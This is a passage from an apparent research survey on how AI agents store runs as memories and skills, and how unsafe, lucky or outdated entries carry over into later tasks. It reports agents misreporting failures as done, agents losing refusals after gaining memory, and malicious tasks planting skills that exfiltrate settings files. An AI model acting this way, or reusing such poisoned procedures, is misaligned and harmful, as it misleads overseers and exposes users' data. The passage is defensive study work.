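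Newer models are not reliably safer. When given a history, GPT-5.2 made harmful choices in all the sales and customer-service cases but in none of the finance cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none in any field, so a model can use this kind of memory without blindly following its ratings. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on small open models, some with further training, which resisted the misleading history in 29% to 73% of cases.

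Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training, which would explain the lower rates in finance and medicine. If so, a rating-based memory may cause most of its harm in routine work, where mistakes such as a wrong refund look harmless.

### Ordinary coding memory and refusals

Shao and colleagues' results on coding memory raise a concern that doesn't depend on a misleading rating or a fooled check. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write malicious software, with those strategies in its prompt.

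The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any memory, but only 54.4% with the memory. It produced seriously harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. Over the same period, its success rate on the software problems rose from 46% to 60%, so the usual measure of a memory's value showed only an improvement.

The cause of the drop is uncertain because the second prompt was much longer and encouraged the agent to learn from past successes. The researchers did not test a prompt of similar length with unrelated content, so some of the drop may come from the new instructions rather than the strategies themselves.

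A simple warning in the prompt helped somewhat. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, while its success on the software problems stayed at 60%. A similar warning lowered the average rate of harmful choices in the rating experiment from 71.8% to 51.4%. Liu and colleagues also found that warnings generally helped the newer models, but only to a limited extent.

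## Risky actions that happened to turn out well

A lucky success can enter a library even when the agent hasn't tried to fool the success check. The agent completed the task, so U(t) is correctly 1, even though the action wasn't worth the risk.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete duplicate customer records from its live database. The agent runs a delete command without first making a backup or counting how many records the command matches. The command happens to remove only duplicates and leaves the database as the company wanted it, so the run passes.

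Whether the agent decided well depends on what it could know before it ran the command: the possible results, how likely each one was and how much each mattered. Suppose that commands written this way have a 5% chance of destroying records that staff would need 200 hours to recreate. A ten-minute backup would prevent the loss. Skipping it saves ten minutes but adds an average of ten hours of staff work (5% of 200), so it was a poor decision even though no records were lost.

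An outcome criterion also discards the more careful run if the agent makes the backup but the connection then drops halfway through the task.

### What a clean run shows about risk

Let p be the chance that an action causes harm each time an agent takes it. If the check detects every harm, a single run passes with probability 1 − p, so the delete command passes 95% of the time. Once the command is in the library, the chance of at least one harm in n uses is

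1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05, this comes to 40% after 10 uses, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that one use doesn't affect the next.

One clean run is only weak evidence that a method is safe rather than careless. If half of the methods an agent tries carry a 5% risk and the other half carry none, 48.7% of the clean runs come from risky methods.

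A long streak of clean runs is better evidence of safety than one clean run. A streak of n clean runs rules out a risk of p or more per run with 95% confidence if (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, because an action with that much risk would produce such a streak no more than one time in 20.

| Risk to rule out | Clean runs needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
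| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

An outcome criterion admits a run after one success, but by this standard one success rules out only risks of 95% or more. For the delete command, even the 1% risk in the table is too high. Skipping the backup saves ten minutes but could lose 200 hours, so it makes sense only if the risk is below 1 in 1,200. Establishing that would take almost 3,600 clean runs, whereas someone who read the trajectory would see at once that the agent had made no backup.

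The streak must also include every attempt. A library with 300 clean runs of the delete command might come from about 316 attempts, 16 of which destroyed data and left no entry, so a builder can't estimate the risk from the library alone.

### Outcome bias in people

People also judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician recommends a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Each student rated the case once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

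Across pairs that differed only in the result, students rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. Most of the students the researchers questioned afterwards thought results should not count. Four said they had ignored the results, but all four had favored successes in their ratings.

A bad result might reveal something about what the physician knew. Baron and Hershey addressed this objection with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the students had the same information as the person choosing. When someone turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, students rated the choice 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble paid off, and −6.5 if it didn't.

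Another experiment is closer to a write policy because it concerned who should make future decisions. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards. Yet when both cards were red, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and 1 became less willing. When both were black, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

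A much larger experiment supports the small original. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one result. Average ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The new design may explain part of the increase, since some of the original students had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Among people who said that results should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

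### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

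In a further study, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If their estimate had not changed, giving people the correct odds may not be enough to make them careful.

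The description of a near miss also affects how people respond to it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment on preparing for hurricanes. People who read about a near miss without any damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about no near miss. A near miss with obvious signs of damage did not have this effect.

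### What carries over to a write policy

Results affect an outcome criterion even more than they affect people's judgments of decisions. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students gave the same rating to the good-outcome and bad-outcome versions of a decision 46% of the time. An outcome criterion always treats such cases differently. If an agent runs the same delete command on two databases and loses data on only one, a system using the criterion stores the run that lost nothing and discards the other.

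Builders also tend to examine failures more closely than successes. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Trace2Skill likewise investigates failed runs far more thoroughly than successful ones.

Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which results are still useful evidence. The first is when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. A check that reads only the final database can't determine whether the agent inspected the table beforehand, so a good result is some evidence that it did. This reason mostly no longer applies when the judge can read the trajectory. The second is a series of similar decisions, where the judge can gradually estimate the odds from the results. A skill library fits this description well, provided it counts failures and has enough runs.

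The psychological explanation probably doesn't apply to agents. Dillon and Tinsley's participants took more risk because they felt safer, whereas an agent may repeat a stored action simply because it tends to copy what it retrieves, or because the skill is code that it runs unchanged. The size of the effect in agents therefore can't be inferred from its size in people. But judge models may have something like outcome bias. In the shortcut experiments described earlier, most of the reviewing models approved more shortcuts when told in their prompt that the tests had passed.

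None of the agent experiments described so far directly tests what happens when an agent stores a risky action that went well. In the closest one, Shao and colleagues' simulated refund agent, the rating rewarded a bad result rather than a lucky good one. A direct test would give an action a known chance of harm, let the agent store the runs that caused no harm, and count how often harm occurs over several hundred later tasks.

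### Requiring a pattern to repeat

One remedy is to store a method only after it has worked more than once. *Reflect After Failure* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in HiMeco, an agent that answers questions about simulated rooms, such as which of two objects is closer to a third. To answer a question, the agent writes a program that moves a camera and analyzes the images. Between rounds, the system looks for routines that occur in several programs, treating two routines as the same if they differ only in details such as object names.

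Each question in a particular scene is an episode. Let X be the set of episodes in which a routine occurs, and X⁺ the subset in which it occurs in a successful run. The routine becomes a candidate skill if

|X| ≥ m and |X⁺| / |X| ≥ θ.

The defaults are m = 2 and θ = 0.6. A routine that has occurred in only two episodes must succeed in both, since one out of two is 50%. With ten episodes, six successes are enough. In most of the tasks, a successful run must also pass a check of the evidence behind the answer. A candidate skill then enters a trial, and the system suspends it if the skill succeeds in less than 60% of the episodes with usable evidence.

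The rule is more lenient than it looks, because an episode counts as a success if the routine succeeds even once. In the middle rounds, the agent attempts each episode three times. If all three attempts use a routine that works 30% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the episode counts as a success 66% of the time.

When the system compares attempts at the same episode to extract a written strategy, it also gives a small score bonus for using fewer actions. A similar score for database work could favor a run that skipped the backup, unless the score also penalized skipping it.

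With GPT-5.6, the full system raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 69.2% on the same 208 episodes it had learned from. Li and colleagues did not report results with other values of m and θ, so it's unclear how much the repetition rule helped. The worst result in these tasks is a wrong answer, so they don't test dangerous actions.

### Having a fresh agent reproduce the success

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for robots. A coding agent writes a program, runs it in a simulator, and repairs it using images and error messages from each step. In the LIBERO-Pro benchmark, it practices each task in 15 starting arrangements of the objects. It then reports what went wrong, what fixed the problem, and which part of the fix might be reusable.

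A new agent, the verifier, receives the proposed skill and attempts the original task on some of the arrangements. It marks each entry as sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent admits only reusable skills whose success the verifier reproduced, and it checks that they use only permitted robot functions.

This procedure has a different agent attempt the task, which can expose a skill whose written instructions leave out a necessary step. It also changes the arrangement of objects, so a skill is less likely to pass because of one lucky starting position. Agent Skill Induction instead repeats the original request, so its test run may benefit from the same lucky circumstances as the first run.

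But there are only 15 arrangements. Even if the verifier used them all and rejected a skill after a single harm, an action with a 5% risk of harm would pass 46% of the time. Fifteen runs without harm rule out only risks above about 18%.

The simulator must also detect any harm the action causes. In one ASPIRE task, a robot had to push a plate to a stove, but a bowl and a box were in the way. Claude Opus 5.5's program pushed both objects aside before moving the plate and succeeded in 84% of the test trials. In a real kitchen, the same move could knock a full bowl onto the floor. Repeating the trials won't reveal that risk if the success check covers only the plate's position.

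Outside a simulator, a judge model may have to decide whether each attempt worked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on robot tasks. This measure averages accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. Because such a judge can be wrong, a streak of its approvals is weaker evidence than a streak of clean runs.

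Lu and colleagues measured how much the detailed feedback and a broader search for programs contributed to ASPIRE's results, but did not compare libraries with and without the verifier.

### Which bad entries repetition catches

The table shows how often five kinds of method would pass different admission rules, assuming runs are independent and the check is always correct.

| Method | 1 success in 1 run | 2 in 2 | At least 6 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
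|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluke that works 10% of the time | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Useful method that fails harmlessly 20% of the time | 80% | 64% | 97% | 11% |
| Action with a 5% chance of serious harm | 95% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
| Action with a 0.1% chance of serious harm | 99.9% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Rule-breaking that always reaches the right result | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

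Requiring success in two runs excludes most flukes. For risky actions, however, a larger sample can weaken the filter if only a share of the runs must succeed. An action with a 5% chance of serious harm has a 90% chance of succeeding in two runs out of two, but it almost always succeeds in at least six out of ten, a rule that tolerates four bad runs. Requiring ten successes out of ten lowers the pass rate only to 60%, and it would exclude most useful methods that sometimes fail harmlessly.

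A builder could avoid part of this trade-off by counting the two kinds of failure separately, tolerating harmless ones and rejecting a method after any serious harm. But ruling out a rare harm would still require hundreds or thousands of clean runs, which soon becomes impractical on real equipment. When ASPIRE controlled a physical robot, its faster Rubik's Cube solution took 39 minutes, so 299 solutions at that speed would take about 194 hours. Repeating a dangerous action on a live system can also cause the harm the test is meant to detect, so the database command would need many separate test copies with realistic differences between them.

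Running the task more times does not help screen out a method that reliably breaks a rule but reaches the right result, as agents did in the hardest BABA-Bench cases, because each new run counts as another success for the faulty procedure.

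## How a stored run becomes a procedure for other tasks

Distillation turns a stored run into a procedure for other tasks, and retrieval supplies that procedure when an agent faces one of them. A bad entry can therefore do more damage than if agents used it only to repeat the original task, because a step that was harmless in the original run may cause harm in a different task.

The airline's "process a refund" workflow came from a careless run, but distilling a careful run can also produce a bad workflow. Suppose a passenger writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks for a refund. The agent makes every check it should, and a model then distills the run into a workflow.

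| What the agent did | What the workflow contains |
|---|---|
| Read that the airline had cancelled the flight | Nothing |
| Opened the passenger's booking | Open {booking-number} |
| Looked up the fare and confirmed that she could have a full refund | Nothing |
| Paid $240 | Pay {amount} |
| Reopened the booking to confirm that the refund was there | Nothing |
| Told the passenger | Confirm the payment |

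### From one refund to every refund

Placeholders let an agent reuse the workflow for all bookings, although the evidence still comes from only one. Agent Workflow Memory includes an example, "Edit and Save Changes", from the administration pages of an online shop. The agent clears a field, types a new value and clicks the save button. Because the field and the value are both placeholders, the same steps could correct a product's description or cut its price. The workflow doesn't specify which fields the agent may change or whom it should ask first.

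In the online version, the model that writes these workflows receives only one run at a time, so it has to guess which steps will recur in other tasks.

The refund was acceptable because the flight had been cancelled. The agent learned this by reading, so a list of its actions can easily leave it out. Some systems omit such facts on purpose. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) prints a memory-writing prompt, inspired by the memory product Mem0, that excludes "one-off procedural details", system policies and any note of where an item came from. The built-in skill writer of Hermes, an open-source agent, must also omit one-off narrative details.

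Such rules keep a store compact, and the airline's policy would presumably still be in the agent's instructions, but the workflow would contain neither the condition nor a reference to it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes the loss of an entry's origin or the merging of scopes as something "no later stage can recover", which is true unless the system also keeps the raw run.

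The two checks disappear for a different reason. Neither changed what the agent did next, because the fare lookup showed that the passenger was eligible and the second look at the booking showed the refund the agent expected. A model writing a short routine could reasonably treat both as incidental. Wang and colleagues found that model-written workflows helped agents avoid unnecessary steps that rule-based workflows sometimes kept, reducing the average on their benchmark from 6.3 steps per task to 5.9. But a single run can't show whether a step was unnecessary or happened to make no difference that time.

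Even if the lookup survives, the workflow may not include what to do when the passenger is ineligible. If nine in ten passengers who ask for a refund are eligible, there is a 90% chance that one careful run contains only a payment. The chance that none of the runs contains a refusal is 73% for three runs and 35% for ten. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), a method that builds skills from successful runs, first rewrites each run as a program with explicit branches, but each run contains only the branch that the agent took.

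A stored procedure's description can match requests that need different handling. "Process a refund for a passenger" is accurate, but it will match almost any refund request. A passenger with a non-refundable ticket may ask in the same words as one with a flexible ticket, so a search that compares the request with the description can't distinguish them. In Agent Workflow Memory, agents used workflows on 94% of WebArena tasks, and Wang and colleagues note that the agents had some trouble recognizing when to depart from one.

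Distillation can also turn a single case into a general policy. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe memories, includes a scenario in which a complaint about time spent on small disputes becomes a rule to refund claims under 15 to 20 yuan without investigation. In another, a forum post about dishonest customers becomes a rule to refuse refund-only requests from any account with a return rate above 15%. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but they show that an overly general rule can hurt customers as well as the company. The memory in Shao and colleagues' customer-service test reduces past refunds to just a success rate of 99.5% and a satisfaction score of 98 out of 100, so an agent can't tell from it which passengers were entitled to a refund.

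A distilled skill can keep the conditions under which it applies. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that a procedure can include preconditions, completion criteria and recovery rules, which matter because an action that is useful in one state may be destructive in another. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a test of whether the conditions on permissions survive. One model writes a memory from a history of authorizations, and a second model decides on new requests using only that memory. The requests come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as the person, action, scope or time, and only one request in each pair is authorized. If the memory records only that a manager approved a refund, the second model can't tell whether the approval covers a different passenger next week.

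### Skills compared with the runs behind them

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested whether distilling a run into a skill adds anything that was not in the run. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B harmful requests along with skills distilled from successful harmless runs. In another condition, they replaced each skill with the run it came from. The table shows how often the agent took at least one unsafe action.

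| What the agent received | Household tasks (%) | Online tools (%) | Computer use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| The original runs | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| The distilled skills | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
| The skills without their steps | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |

On household tasks, the original runs made almost no difference, while the distilled skills raised the rate by 15 points. The gap between runs and skills is much less certain in the other two columns, where it is six requests out of 101 and four out of 65. Distillation changed the wording, structure, length and level of detail at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The last row suggests that the list of steps had more effect than the description.

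Better retrieval made agents act unsafely more often, since skills that match a request help an agent carry it out even when it is harmful. Across five models and the same three benchmarks, agents acted unsafely on 53.4% of harmful requests when they received the best-matching skills, compared with 43.4% when they received random skills from the same library and 39.1% when they received unrelated text of the same length.

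In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with Agent Workflow Memory. After the agents stored workflows from harmless web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 50% of the harmful requests in a browser benchmark, up from 37%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 23%, up from 17%. In a second experiment with a different memory system, GPT-4o's rate rose to 51%. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was only 38%, so the memory's content was responsible and not just the longer prompt.

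Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to stored successes showing an agent how to proceed but not when to stop. The refund workflow is missing a branch for the same reason, since its library contains payments but no refusals. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

In both papers, the later request was itself harmful. Carryover harm is more worrying in one respect, because the user makes an ordinary request and has no reason to expect trouble.

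### Three gates between a bad run and later harm

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues measured carryover harm directly. They divide the path to it into three gates:

1. Writing: the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. Retrieval: a later task loads that skill.
3. Execution: the agent follows the skill and causes harm.

SkillMisevo-Bench records each gate separately, because a single rate of harm at the end would not show where the path broke. It has 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode starts with three rounds of three malicious tasks followed by three related harmless ones, and the system updates the library after every three tasks. The episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session, and any harm there counts as carryover harm.

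Every task starts in a fresh software environment with no files, running programs or chat history from earlier tasks, so only the library carries over. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks with a library that never changed.

### Three ways to lose a boundary

Mao and colleagues built the episodes by running an automated search for pairs of tasks in which a skill from a malicious task was unsafe or made a harmless task harmful. They kept three patterns that persisted when they repeated the tests, each of which depends on losing a different distinction.

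In label-conditioned reuse, a malicious task attaches an unsafe procedure to an ordinary label such as "monitoring" or "setup". The label becomes the stored skill's trigger, so when a user later asks for ordinary monitoring, the agent retrieves the unsafe procedure. The airline's workflow has the same structure, with "process a refund" as the label and payment without verification as the procedure.

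Dual-use boundary loss occurs when a skill keeps the general method but drops the limits on what data the agent may collect, where it may send that data or what access it may use. It concerns tasks that do the same kind of job within different limits. For example, two tasks might both synchronize files, but one sends private data to an unverified address.

In compositional spillover, a stored skill contains a chain of steps, such as collecting data, processing it and sending it somewhere. A later task needs only the first two steps, and the result should stay on the same computer. Because the skill contains the whole chain, the agent also sends the data out, as if that were part of the task.

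The final request can look ordinary. In one episode, a user asked for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer does something such as switch to another version of the code. The user wanted the hook to send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to the team's server and to become the standard convention. Claude Code did as asked, and a method called AutoSkill turned the run into a skill for a "config-sync hook".

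In the new session, the user asked only for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project, including the in-house "config-sync". Without a changing library, the agent wrote a script that copied templates locally, but with the library it retrieved the skill and wrote a hook that sent the contents of the settings files to a server. Both versions did what the user asked, so a check of usefulness alone would have passed both.

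### How far the harm carried over

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and six methods for writing skills, one of which works only with Hermes. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused carryover harm. Judge models classified these outcomes. A second judge from a different developer counted 14 combinations with carryover harm, and its classifications matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of runs.

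Usefulness and harm often rose together. Compared with an unchanged library, the evolving library increased completion of harmless tasks during learning in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Of the 15 combinations that caused carryover harm, 12 also had higher completion rates on new-session tasks than the same agent with an unchanged library, so a builder who checked only completion rates would have kept most of these harmful combinations.

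The same method could cause much more harm with one agent than with another. AutoSkill caused harm on 14.7% of new-session tasks with OpenClaw and 29.3% with Codex. By the main judge's count, another method, SkillOpt, wrote unsafe skills but caused no carryover harm with any agent.

A few malicious tasks were enough to raise carryover harm. For two of the combinations, the researchers stopped an episode after zero, three, six or nine malicious tasks and then ran the new session. Average carryover harm was 16.0% after no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so the first three accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Completion of the new tasks also rose, from 30.0% after no malicious tasks to 55.3% after three.

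The size of the increase is more reliable than the harm rates themselves, because Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm on 34.7% of new-session tasks in this series but on 16.0% in the main experiment with the same sequence of tasks.

Mixing harmless and malicious tasks within each update changed carryover harm by no more than 2.5 points compared with keeping them in separate updates. In the coding chains described earlier, by contrast, adding honest solutions made shortcuts disappear. One possible reason for the difference is that the coding agents saw a random selection of past submissions, while a skill library returns the entry that fits the topic. Adding harmless skills on other topics won't change which entry the agent gets when a user asks for a config-sync hook.

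### What the benchmark doesn't settle

The unsafe runs came from requests an attacker might write, at least some of which told the agent to save the result as a standard. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, mean carryover harm across the 21 combinations fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and the agents completed about as many new-session tasks as before. So such harm would probably be rare in a library built only from ordinary requests.

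The control is less reassuring about corrupt successes, because the judge looked for only one particular harmful result in each episode, such as private data leaving the computer. A skill that paid refunds without checking eligibility would have counted as harmful only if the judge was looking for that result.

All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the differences between them come from the surrounding software. A model with stronger or weaker safety training might give quite different rates. The paper also tests a defence, SafeEvolve, which acts when the system writes a skill and when it retrieves one.

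Most of the six methods don't use an outcome criterion, so the benchmark tests one only indirectly. SkillsVote comes closest to using one because it learns only from successful runs. On malicious tasks, the researchers counted a run as successful if the agent completed the harmful task the user requested. This is realistic for a check that covers only whether the agent fulfilled the request. With SkillsVote, carryover harm was 18.7% for Claude Code and 2.7% for OpenClaw.

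EvoSkill learns from failed runs instead of successful ones. On malicious tasks, refusals counted as failures, so EvoSkill treated them as faults to correct. It caused carryover harm on 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent. Learning from failures therefore won't protect a library if the definition of success is wrong. Three other methods, AutoSkill, SkillClaw and the one built into Hermes, learn from both successful and failed runs.

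### When a correct run goes out of date

A stored run can cause trouble even without an attacker or a careless agent. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a run was correct but the tool it used has since changed.

They built a simple calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar field for the people invited to an event is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In another case, priority 1 changes from the highest priority to the lowest. The changes are silent because the service accepts a request in the old form and returns the same reply as for a correct one. An event created with the old field name ends up with no participants.

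An agent did a task on one version, then a similar task on the same version or the other. Xu and colleagues kept the first run only if a program confirmed that the stored result matched the request. Otherwise they discarded it and let the agent try again, up to ten times. This amounts to an outcome criterion with a very accurate success check.

The table shows the average results for six models when the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning.

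| Earlier experience | Success on the final task |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| From the current version | 100% |
| From the other version | 23% |

Experience helped agents greatly while the tool stayed the same but hurt them after it changed. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of change, but those with outdated experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. In some cases, the agent used the old field name even though the tool definition it was given contained the current one.

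The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation, and at most 6% searched it before making a change. They also rarely noticed when they failed: with complete documentation, they reported 347 of 348 failures as done. If the success check had relied on the agent's own report, nearly all of those failures would have entered the library as new successes and reinforced the outdated one.

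These results came from earlier tasks that were still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested stored skills, each made up of a Python script the agent had written and an accompanying note. The final task required information from the earlier one. Agents succeeded 91% of the time with a current skill and 61% with an outdated one, a smaller drop than in the conversation, where success fell from 100% to 47%.

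Agents succeeded less often after a change when they had seen more earlier successes. They succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. Requiring a method to work several times before storing it can screen out flukes, but agents that see all those successes may become less likely to check whether the method still works.

The services were small and artificial, each change affected one detail, and the agents ran without planning or verification software. The experiment shows how badly a correct entry can fail after a silent change, but not how often such changes happen in practice.

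### Copying the check along with the call

One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, nearly always recovered from the changes that were completely documented. Each time it modified something, it read the stored result back and corrected any error. The other models did this less often or not at all. In the main test, 97 runs began with the old form and then read the result back, and 94 of them succeeded.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether an example could teach this habit. They replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, which made the correct call for its version of the tool. In one form, the example then read the result back.

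| Earlier task in the conversation | Agents that read the result back | Success after a change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30% | 46% |
| Hand-written, without the check | 17% | 58% |
| Hand-written, with the check | 84% | 88% |

The agents copied the check along with the call. The fairest comparison is between the two hand-written versions, which differ mainly in whether they include the check. Including it raised success by 30 points. All the earlier tasks in the table had reached the right result, so an outcome criterion would have treated them as equally good.

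However, agents didn't copy every kind of check. In another condition, the agent's general instructions required it to read the documentation before changing anything. It did so in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones, and success fell to 29%. One model reasoned that it could search again but already knew the format. Agents may skip a lookup when they think they still have the answer, but they have no earlier answer to reuse when checking the result of a new action.

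The refund workflow lost one check of each kind. Reopening the booking would reveal a failed payment, but only the fare lookup would show that the passenger was ineligible, and its result varies by passenger. A useful workflow would therefore have to require a new lookup for every booking and include instructions for handling ineligible passengers. We don't yet know whether agents would follow such a step reliably, because Xu and colleagues tested the copied check in a conversation, not in a distilled skill.

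Checks also add model calls, which are easy to notice when nothing has changed. With current experience and complete documentation, agents succeeded every time with an average of 2.9 model calls. When their experience was outdated, an instruction to verify the result raised success from 46% to 91%, but the average task took 6.5 calls. A system that prefers shorter successful runs will tend to remove checks while they seem unnecessary, so the library won't have them when a tool changes.

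The condition on the steps, G, therefore has to apply to the finished skill as well as to the run. A process criterion could correctly admit the refund run because the agent looked up the fare, but the model that distils the run could then delete the lookup. The stored workflow would be no safer than one from an agent that never checked the fare.

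## Admission rules that also examine how the task was done

The simplest process criterion turns Cao and colleagues' product of task success and rule conditions into a write policy. A system stores a run t only if

U(t) × g₁(t) × g₂(t) × … × gₙ(t) = 1,

where each g is 1 if the run met a particular condition and 0 if it didn't.

The refund condition must state explicitly that, before each refund, the agent looked up eligibility for the same booking and received a reply allowing the refund. A looser condition could be met by an agent that paid first and checked eligibility afterwards, or that checked another of the passenger's trips. A program can test the full condition without a judge model.

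### What the log must hold

According to Cao and colleagues, ordinary logs record which tools an agent called and with what parameters, but don't link the agent's statements to the data and rules behind them. Their own format records the state of the database and the session at each step, what the agent had observed, and what the agent and the user each read, changed and said. For the refund condition and the related checks on honesty and consent, the airline would need to log:

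- the eligibility lookup, with its time, booking number and reply
- the refund call, with its time, booking number and amount
- all messages between the agent and the passenger
- whether the passenger had proved her identity before the agent opened her booking
- the refund rules in force that day

One of GPT-5's airline runs shows why the replies and messages matter. A customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as regular, then transferred her to a human colleague and described her as a Gold member in the summary. The run passed because the agent had made the expected lookup and changed no records. A gate that tested only for the lookup would also have passed it, but comparing the summary with the tool's reply exposes the error.

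Even a complete log doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. Suppose an agent looks up every fare but would pay whatever the lookup returned. As long as the passengers are eligible, its log is identical to a careful agent's. Cao and colleagues suggest logging the agent's reasoning to catch correct behaviour based on flawed inference, though this takes more time and tokens.

### Two working systems

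*EWAM* (2026) applies this kind of gate to a simulated robot arm that puts bananas in a bowl. The system writes a run to memory only if the run meets six thresholds, including a safety score of at least 0.75, a task score of at least 0.80, a limit on grip force, a path of at most 1.2 metres and a time of at most 15 seconds. It logs rejected runs for diagnosis but doesn't learn from them.

The robot completed every trial with or without EWAM, so success alone couldn't have separated good runs from bad ones. Collisions fell from 3.2 per episode to 0.3 with EWAM, but the gate's share of that improvement is unknown because no tested variant removed only the gate. The thresholds also suit only this kind of task, and limits on time and distance would penalize a robot that paused to check something.

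*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service with strict rules about evidence. A new skill requires a success confirmed by a tool, an authorized person or an outside system; the agent's own report doesn't count. A model then writes the skill and cites logged events for each claim. Code rejects citations that match no event, and a second model role checks whether the events support the claims. A failed attempt may support a warning, but never a step in the procedure.

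The careless refund workflow could pass all of these checks, because the database comparison would confirm the success and the agent did carry out each of the three steps. The checks establish that the events happened, but not that the agent was allowed to do what it did. A customer can partly address this by requiring a person to approve any skill that uses selected tools, such as the refund tool. The tests measured only performance. Zep's skills raised weaker models' pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on tasks that a stronger model had already attempted.

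### Skill-V: a contract for each skill

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches checkable conditions to the skills themselves. Each skill has a contract that contains its purpose, procedure and version history, along with a rubric. The rubric specifies when the skill applies and lists weighted criteria, such as required steps, forbidden behaviour and stopping conditions. Some criteria are "hard", which means that a run must meet them whatever its total score.

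A program checks the criteria by matching patterns in the recorded actions and observations. It ignores the agent's reasoning, so a step the agent planned but never took doesn't count. The program combines the criteria from every contract that applies to the task, and a run passes if it meets criteria worth at least 70% of the total weight and violates no hard criterion.

Every five training steps, a model reads up to five failed runs and proposes new skills that might have prevented the failures. The agent can use these skills immediately, before they have a rubric, so rubrics don't control what enters the library. The system later revises skills by comparing each rubric verdict with the outcome.

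| Rubric verdict | Outcome | Skill-V's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Success | The rubric has support |
| Fail | Failure | The rubric is consistent with the result |
| Pass | Failure | The rubric may be too permissive |
| Fail | Success | The rubric may be too strict |

When the rubric and the outcome disagree, a model proposes a revision to the rubric, and a program replays past runs against the old and new versions. The new version must do no worse than the old one on three measures: the share of runs where rubric and outcome disagree, the share of successes that the rubric rejects, and balanced accuracy. If the revision changes a hard criterion, at least one measure must improve.

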